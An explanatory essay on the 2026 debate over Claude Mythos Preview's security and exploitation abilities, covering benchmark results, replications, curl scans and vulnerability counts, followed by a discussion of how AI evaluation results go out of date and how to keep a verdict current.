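Some early tests, including AISI's, used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one partners received on 7 April. That early version was close to GPT-5.5, and each finished 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. The sceptics read these scores correctly but applied them to the partners' version, which had the same name.

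The other reason was that the tests had become too easy. AISI has six puzzles that take experts eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed a token limit. METR's tasks had also become too easy to measure Mythos Preview's time horizon.

Epoch AI therefore built a security version of its Capabilities Index from about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones. Most of them measure exploitation. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. If a model scores $s$, the trend predicts $\hat{s}$ for its release date, and the trend rises by $r$ points a month, the model is

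$$\frac{s-\hat{s}}{r}$$

months ahead. By this measure the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

The overlap between the two intervals is weaker evidence of a tie than it looks, because some of the uncertainty is about the trend line, and an error there would shift both models' estimates in the same direction.

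Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on each test. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws, but its makers think only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited under the test's rules. Epoch AI therefore counted 65% as a perfect score, so a model that exploited 52% of the flaws would get 80%. The index changed little with any ceiling of 50% or higher.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a benchmark that Anthropic built. Anthropic also supported the development of ExploitGym and ExploitBench. But AISI, a government institute, built and ran its own networks, and its results also support the claim about exploitation, which has held up well.

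### Small models and flaws that were already known

Evidence against the other half of the claim came quickly. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes an experiment by AISLE, a start-up that uses AI to find software flaws. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the code containing one of Anthropic's showcased flaws. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Their answers on the subtler, 27-year-old flaw ranged from a nearly complete explanation to a confident statement that the code was sound.

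Cheap, widely available models could therefore recognise some of these flaws when given the relevant code. Fort acknowledges that this doesn't show the small models could have found the flaws themselves, because AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code from a very large program and told the models what it was for.

A reader then asked how the models would do on repaired code. AISLE gave six of them the code with the first flaw fixed, three times each. One model correctly called it safe every time, another did so twice and a third once. The other three never did, and invented reasons why it was still dangerous. In total, 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms.

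False alarms matter enormously when flaws are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the functions in a program are flawed, and a model catches all of them but also flags a share $f$ of the sound ones, the share of its warnings that are real is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 6,660 false alarms along with the ten real ones. Repaired code looks a lot like flawed code, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code should be lower. But even at 5% there would be about 500 false alarms, and only about 2% of the warnings would be real.

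Fort replies that the software and expertise around the model should filter out the false alarms, and that this system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in making this argument, but its record also supports it. Since mid-2025 its system, running on a variety of models, has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed. That is better evidence than the experiment, because nobody told those models where to look.

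Other replications gave mixed results. The Decoder reports that the security company Vidoc paired GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an openly available coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the 27-year-old flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models found a second flaw in every run, and both analyzed a third incorrectly. Aspen Digital describes another replication by Niels Provos, who used commercially available Claude models in a good harness. All of these researchers tested models on flaws that Mythos Preview had already found. They could show that older models find some of the same flaws, but they couldn't know how many of the undisclosed 99% those models would miss.

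Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in a direct comparison by XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW's chart shows about 11 successes per miss for Mythos Preview and about 7.5 for GPT-5.5. The lead looks smaller when these figures are converted to success rates, which are roughly 92% and 88%.

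XBOW also considered price and found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Mythos Preview could therefore be the best model for a fixed number of tokens but not for a fixed budget.

### One minor flaw in curl

The best-known evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a data transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so someone else ran the scan for him. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" security flaws in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that his team accepted one of the five and rated it low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement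 about the model was "primarily marketing".

People who quote him often leave out his caveats. This was one scan of one program, and the model might do better elsewhere. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. He thinks all modern AI models are good at this work, and a project that hasn't used them will probably find a huge number of flaws when it does.

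Epoch AI took the curl result to mean that earlier AI tools had apparently already found everything Mythos Preview would have found. Later events make that doubtful. In late May, Stenberg expected curl to reach thirty published flaws for 2026 by the middle of the year. By November his team had confirmed 81, and every recent report had involved AI. Some of the flaws may be in code written after the scan, but the rise is so large that curl evidently still had many flaws that the scan missed. Nobody knows whether Mythos Preview would have found more of them with a larger budget or a different set-up, so the elicitation gap applies here too.

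Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a second scan in November, by a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. (Open-source software is free for anyone to read and change.) Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses. It reported 45 security flaws, and curl's developers sorted them as follows:

| Developers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
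| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's reports, 91% identified a real defect and 11% identified a security flaw. The developers had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the second figure. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought they classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

### More reported flaws, and more money spent looking

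On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

The number of serious flaws in public records has also risen sharply. Epoch AI counted those published by 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. These numbers will probably grow, because flaws take time to reach the records.

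The rise can't show how much better the model is, because the organisations were also looking much harder. Roughly, the number of flaws found is

$$N = E \times y,$$

where $E$ is the money spent on searching and $y$ is the number of flaws found per dollar. A rise of 262% means that $N$ was 3.62 times the baseline. If spending stayed the same, the yield rose 3.62 times. If spending doubled, the yield rose 1.81 times, and if spending also rose 3.62 times, the yield did not change at all. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI had a similar programme, but nobody published what the 21 organisations spent before and after.

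The partners' own reports have the same problem. Mozilla's figures come closest to a comparison because they cover the same browser, but they don't hold the budget or method fixed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the results to Mythos Preview "and other AI models". Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running the model on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories, but Cloudflare considered a clean comparison with earlier models difficult. The partners also had free use of the model, so they weren't neutral judges.

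Companies outside the programme also found plenty of flaws once they started looking. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), a security expert, Venables, describes firms that couldn't get Mythos Preview, ran an ordinary model on their code instead, and "freaked out anyway". This is an anecdote, but we would expect it if much of the rise in flaws found came from the effort put into looking.

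A fair test would give two models the same unfamiliar software and the same budget, and have experts check the findings without knowing which model produced them. No such test appears to have been published, and Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to be useful. Epoch therefore left open how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's clearer advantages were raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The model's skill at exploitation partly explains the fewer false alarms, because turning a suspected flaw into a working attack confirms that the flaw is real.

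### What happened to the reported flaws

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source software, and by 22 May it had found 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection is sound only if the 1,752 were typical of the rest. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, about 92% of the possible flaws across all severity levels had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic.

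Developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier found this suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. He also flatly denied that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models. Anthropic explained that people could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some volunteer developers had asked the company to slow down. Stenberg's account of his own working hours makes this explanation believable, and a slow rate of repair is little evidence about whether the flaws are real.

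By September, 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached Anthropic's public ledger, according to Garrity's (2026) review for the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Developers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's accuracy figure, which was 91.4% by then, because the ledger has more withdrawals than fixes. That comparison is misleading, since most entries were still waiting for a decision and rejecting a report is usually quicker than repairing a program. The 245 withdrawals are 9% of the ledger, about the error rate that Anthropic's figure implies, though more of the waiting reports could still turn out to be wrong. Anthropic itself calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure than the number of findings that reviewers accept as real.

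Garrity's finding about severity is more damaging. Where the ledger gives both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that high. This weakens Epoch AI's suggestion that the model is good at judging severity, though it could still be better at this than older models. XBOW also found the model weaker at tasks that required judgement. The headline counts of "serious" flaws are probably too high, since many of them rest on the model's own ratings.

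### After the wider release

On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026) noted that the company had at first considered such models too dangerous to release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had blocked Fable 5 from security tasks and had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer those requests. The public got most of the new model's abilities but not the disputed one, so the release doesn't show that the danger had been exaggerated. The lack of a catastrophe in those months is also weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because few people could have used it to cause one.

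Approved organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. It was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at exploitation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme had by then grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, and that Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

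A restricted release gives defenders time only until someone else offers the same ability without restrictions. In July AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in security skills. The same delay would put the arrival of a downloadable equal of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict this, because the downloadable models it tested had caught up only with models from before the jump in April.

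## How evidence goes out of date and opinion lags behind

Some sceptics thought Claude Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on scores from an earlier checkpoint. Scores for older models mislead in the same way, often for much longer. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI's corrections to faulty problems may explain part of the rise, but anyone still quoting "below 10%" that summer greatly underestimated what AI could do.

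### The Frontier Lag audit

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the AI models tested in academic studies trail the best available. They searched a research database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that had tested a named language model on applied work such as medicine, law, education or programming. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, and expressed the gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

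The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, and it grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. Only about 17% of the papers had tested the best model available.

Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace the median gap is worth

$$\frac{10.45}{14} \times 12 \approx 9 \text{ months}$$

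of progress, and it grows by about three and a half months each year. The conversion is rough, because the pace has changed. From March 2023 to April 2026 it averaged about 12.5 points a year, which would make the gap ten months.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% a year. A general conclusion can be fair if the researchers tested many leading models, and the audit doesn't identify those cases. But a doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" can't tell whether the researchers used the best model of the year or a free one from 2023. An AI model classified the abstracts, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected its count using 231 papers they had labelled themselves. One coder's labels would give 50.2% and the other's 58.6%, so the 52.5% figure is approximate.

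### The missing test dates

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't report. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the others, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

| Assumption about the test date | Median gap (points) | Months at 14 points a year |
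|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 13 |
| 180 days earlier (main result) | 10.45 | 9 |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 | 3 |
| Only the 746 papers with a usable stated date | 3.52 | 3 |

Researchers who state the date may be generally more careful and choose newer models. The usual delay may also be closer to a year than to six months, since assuming a year gives almost the same gap for the whole collection. In that case, researchers choose fairly current models, and the evidence is out of date mainly because publication is slow.

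On the day a typical paper comes out, its best model is already about 15 points behind. It makes little difference to a reader how much of the delay comes from the choice of model and how much from publication. A year later the gap is about 29 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4o, the most common main model in papers from early 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released that March.

### Older models, cheaper models and undisclosed settings

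Some researchers test old models. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or something older. Most of these papers say only "ChatGPT", though, so some may have used a newer version. Gringras and Salahshoor count "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. When they instead infer the version from the date, the overall median gap falls to 9.01 points.

Others choose a cheaper model when a better one is already available. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 12.63 points below GPT-4, which came out three months earlier. Converting that gap into months would make no sense, because waiting didn't cause it.

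Gringras and Salahshoor examined 4,014 papers for which the same model family included a better model, released within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. Because they selected only papers for which a better model existed, the difference had to be positive and can't show that researchers in general prefer cheap models. The median also depends on one pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of the papers. Their listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier than the listed date. Using OpenAI's date puts the pair outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

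The third source of lag is missing information about settings. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 2.2% of the abstracts about such models, and 21.2% of the full texts, state which setting the researchers used. When a paper omits the setting, readers can't correct for a test weakened by having reasoning off, though the researchers may well have had it on.

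Small handicaps add up quickly. If a test loses 5% of a model's best performance in each of nine independent ways, it keeps only

$$0.95^9 \approx 63\%.$$

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified that falls to 9.9% after nine downgrades. They estimated six of the downgrades from loosely related comparisons, and the three measured ones also involve a change of model, so the 9.9% is only illustrative.

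### What an old finding is still worth

Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies, so the audit doesn't show that a newer model would reverse any particular finding. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best, but found no clear difference (0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval that includes zero).

Findings that a model could do a task should stay reliable for longer than findings that it couldn't. If a model from 2024 could summarise a contract, its successors very probably can too, unless the developer has blocked the task, as Anthropic did with security work in Fable 5. A 2024 model's failure at the same task is only weak evidence that a model 30 points higher on the index would fail. A literature review that gives both kinds of finding equal weight will tend to underrate current AI, even if every study in it was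 sound.

### A reporting checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test AI models.

| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the test |
| Comparison | Why they chose this tier of model; whether the claim concerns the best AI, AI in ordinary use or this tier only; any human or other comparison |
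| Set-up | Whether reasoning was on; how much effort; tools and web access; surrounding software; prompts |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

Medicine already has checklists for clinical trials of AI (CONSORT-AI), prediction models (TRIPOD-LLM) and studies of diagnostic accuracy (STARD-AI). None covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an ordinary commercial model a set of questions. Even papers in leading medical journals omit details of how the model was tested. An earlier audit of 159 papers, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 96.9% reported the model version, but only 49.1% reported the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access.

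Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the exact model version, the scope of the claim or, where it applies, the reasoning setting. Reporting these takes about two sentences. Their list leaves out the test date, although they had to guess it for most of their own sample because the papers didn't report it. Their separate specification would instead reject papers that lack the version or the date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two rules. The version and date seem the better minimum, because they let a reader look up how far behind the model was.

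Even an exact version name can be ambiguous. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5's safeguards made it refuse some test prompts. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded Opus 4.8 taking over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. If every task counts equally, the choice of how to handle refusals could change the score by up to about 8 points, and both results would be listed as "Fable 5".

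A paper that tested a model from 2023 can also satisfy all 13 items. The checklist helps readers recognise old evidence, but new tests need funding.

### Judging a machine by its mistakes

Most people don't read evaluations. They try a system a few times, or watch someone else try it, and generalise.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose whether to base their reward on a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

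Reacting strongly to a mistake can be rational. Suppose a system is equally likely to be a good one, which gives 95% right answers, or a poor one, which gives 60%. A single right answer raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 61%, but a single wrong answer lowers it to 11%. People in the experiments erred by holding the same mistake against the algorithm more than against the human, so they often picked the worse forecaster.

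Later experiments found limits to this aversion. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that it disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion (2020)*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. An employer might therefore win over reluctant staff by letting them edit an AI's work, but their willingness to use it wouldn't show that it is good enough.

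Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A statistical model fitted to these judgements predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

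A model's success on one question could still lead people to trust it too much on another. People who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but Llama 2 got the economic question right and the arithmetic wrong. Language models often have such gaps, which would be odd in a person.

A more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model soon learn to give it only arithmetic. Users of the stronger one may assume it can do all mathematics, and if they ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

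Vafa and colleagues also conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, because people's expectations matched GPT-4's performance worst of eight models when mistakes had very serious consequences. The evidence for this is thin. In that case, their measure depends almost entirely on how much people doubted answers that were wrong. That doubt was 37.9% for GPT-4 and 39.2% for Alpaca, a much smaller model. They estimated it from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. It matters more that, by this estimate, people were about 60% confident in wrong answers from each of the eight models.

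People can also overestimate how much AI helps their own work. The programmers in METR's first trial thought that AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down.

Neither the 2015 experiments nor Vafa and colleagues' survey gave people an improved version to judge, so they can't show how fast opinions recover after an upgrade. Still, there is reason to expect distrust to last longer than excessive trust. People who trust a system too much keep using it and will probably run into its mistakes if they are easy to notice, while people who give up after a bad week see no more results. A client who stopped using AI agents in October 2025, when the best one completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, would have had no occasion to notice that the figure had reached about 16% by July.

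### Correcting an old result with a trend

A reader who has only an old result can ask how fast the field has moved since. AISI tracks this for hacking with time horizons like METR's, but at a success rate of 80%. If the horizon of the best models doubles every $d$ months, a horizon of $h_0$ grows after $t$ months to

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes, AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

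The February estimate had looked solid. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's results on software tasks implied 4.2 months. These checks showed that the estimate described the past well, but they couldn't show that the pace would stay the same.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. The limit is sensible for measuring the pace of progress, but the resulting horizons understate what an attacker could do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

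Extending a past trend can give a better forecast than assuming no progress, even if the trend later changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Someone who extended the old pace that month from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.6 would have expected a best score of about 144 in April 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that level more than a year early, and the best model of April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. The forecast would have been 18 points too low, compared with 34 points for someone who assumed no progress.

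That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and extrapolating a trend can't predict a change of method like this. Progress could also slow if a method stops producing gains. Trends also mislead when the test runs out of hard tasks, as AISI's nearly has, or when it measures something other than the intended use. A warehouse operator can't tell from a 14-point rise in a general index whether a model has got better at reading labels in photographs.

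A trend can therefore show that a verdict is probably out of date, but it is poor evidence for a new one. A clinic that rejected a model a year ago can conclude that its old test is weak evidence about current models, but not that they are ready. Developers also expect their own models to date quickly. According to The Decoder, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's attack testing for the Mythos programme, said that within a year the model would probably look "quite dumb" beside newer ones.

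### Keeping a verdict current

The clinic can make its verdict easier to update by recording a few details when it runs the test. Here is an invented record for an AI system that drafts referral letters:

| Detail | Record |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | The provider's exact version name, high reasoning effort, no web access |
| Dates | 12 to 16 October 2026 |
| Result | 170 of 200 letters acceptable on the first attempt |
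| Verdict | Not ready to send letters without a doctor's check |
| Failed tasks | The 30 rejected letters, with reasons, kept private |
| What would change the verdict | At least 190 of 200, with no wrong doses |
| Repeat by | April 2027, or sooner if a new version passes most of the failed tasks |

Setting the condition in advance keeps enthusiasts from lowering the standard after an impressive demonstration and sceptics from raising it each time a model improves.

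Few clinics could review 200 letters every time a new model comes out. OpenAI alone released new models in February, March, April, July and September 2026. A clinic could instead test each new version on the 30 letters that an earlier one got wrong, and repeat the full test only if the new version gets most of them right.

Chance can make this shortcut misleading. Suppose the old model had the same 85% chance of success on every letter. If the clinic reran it, unchanged, on the 30 letters it had failed, it would get about 25 right and appear much better than before. It would also fail about 25 of the 170 it had passed. The clinic should therefore run the old version several times on each failed letter and keep the letters it fails consistently. It should also rerun some of the letters that passed, because an update can break things that used to work.

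A full retest should include new letters. By then the staff will have adjusted their instructions to deal with the old failures, so success on the original 200 letters would partly reflect those adjustments.

The date for repeating the test matters most after a negative verdict, because a clinic that isn't using a system won't see for itself that the system has changed. At 14 points a year, the best models would gain about 7 points in six months, slightly less than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. If nobody has rerun the test by the end of April, the clinic should record the current models as untested and stop citing the October result as a reason not to use them.
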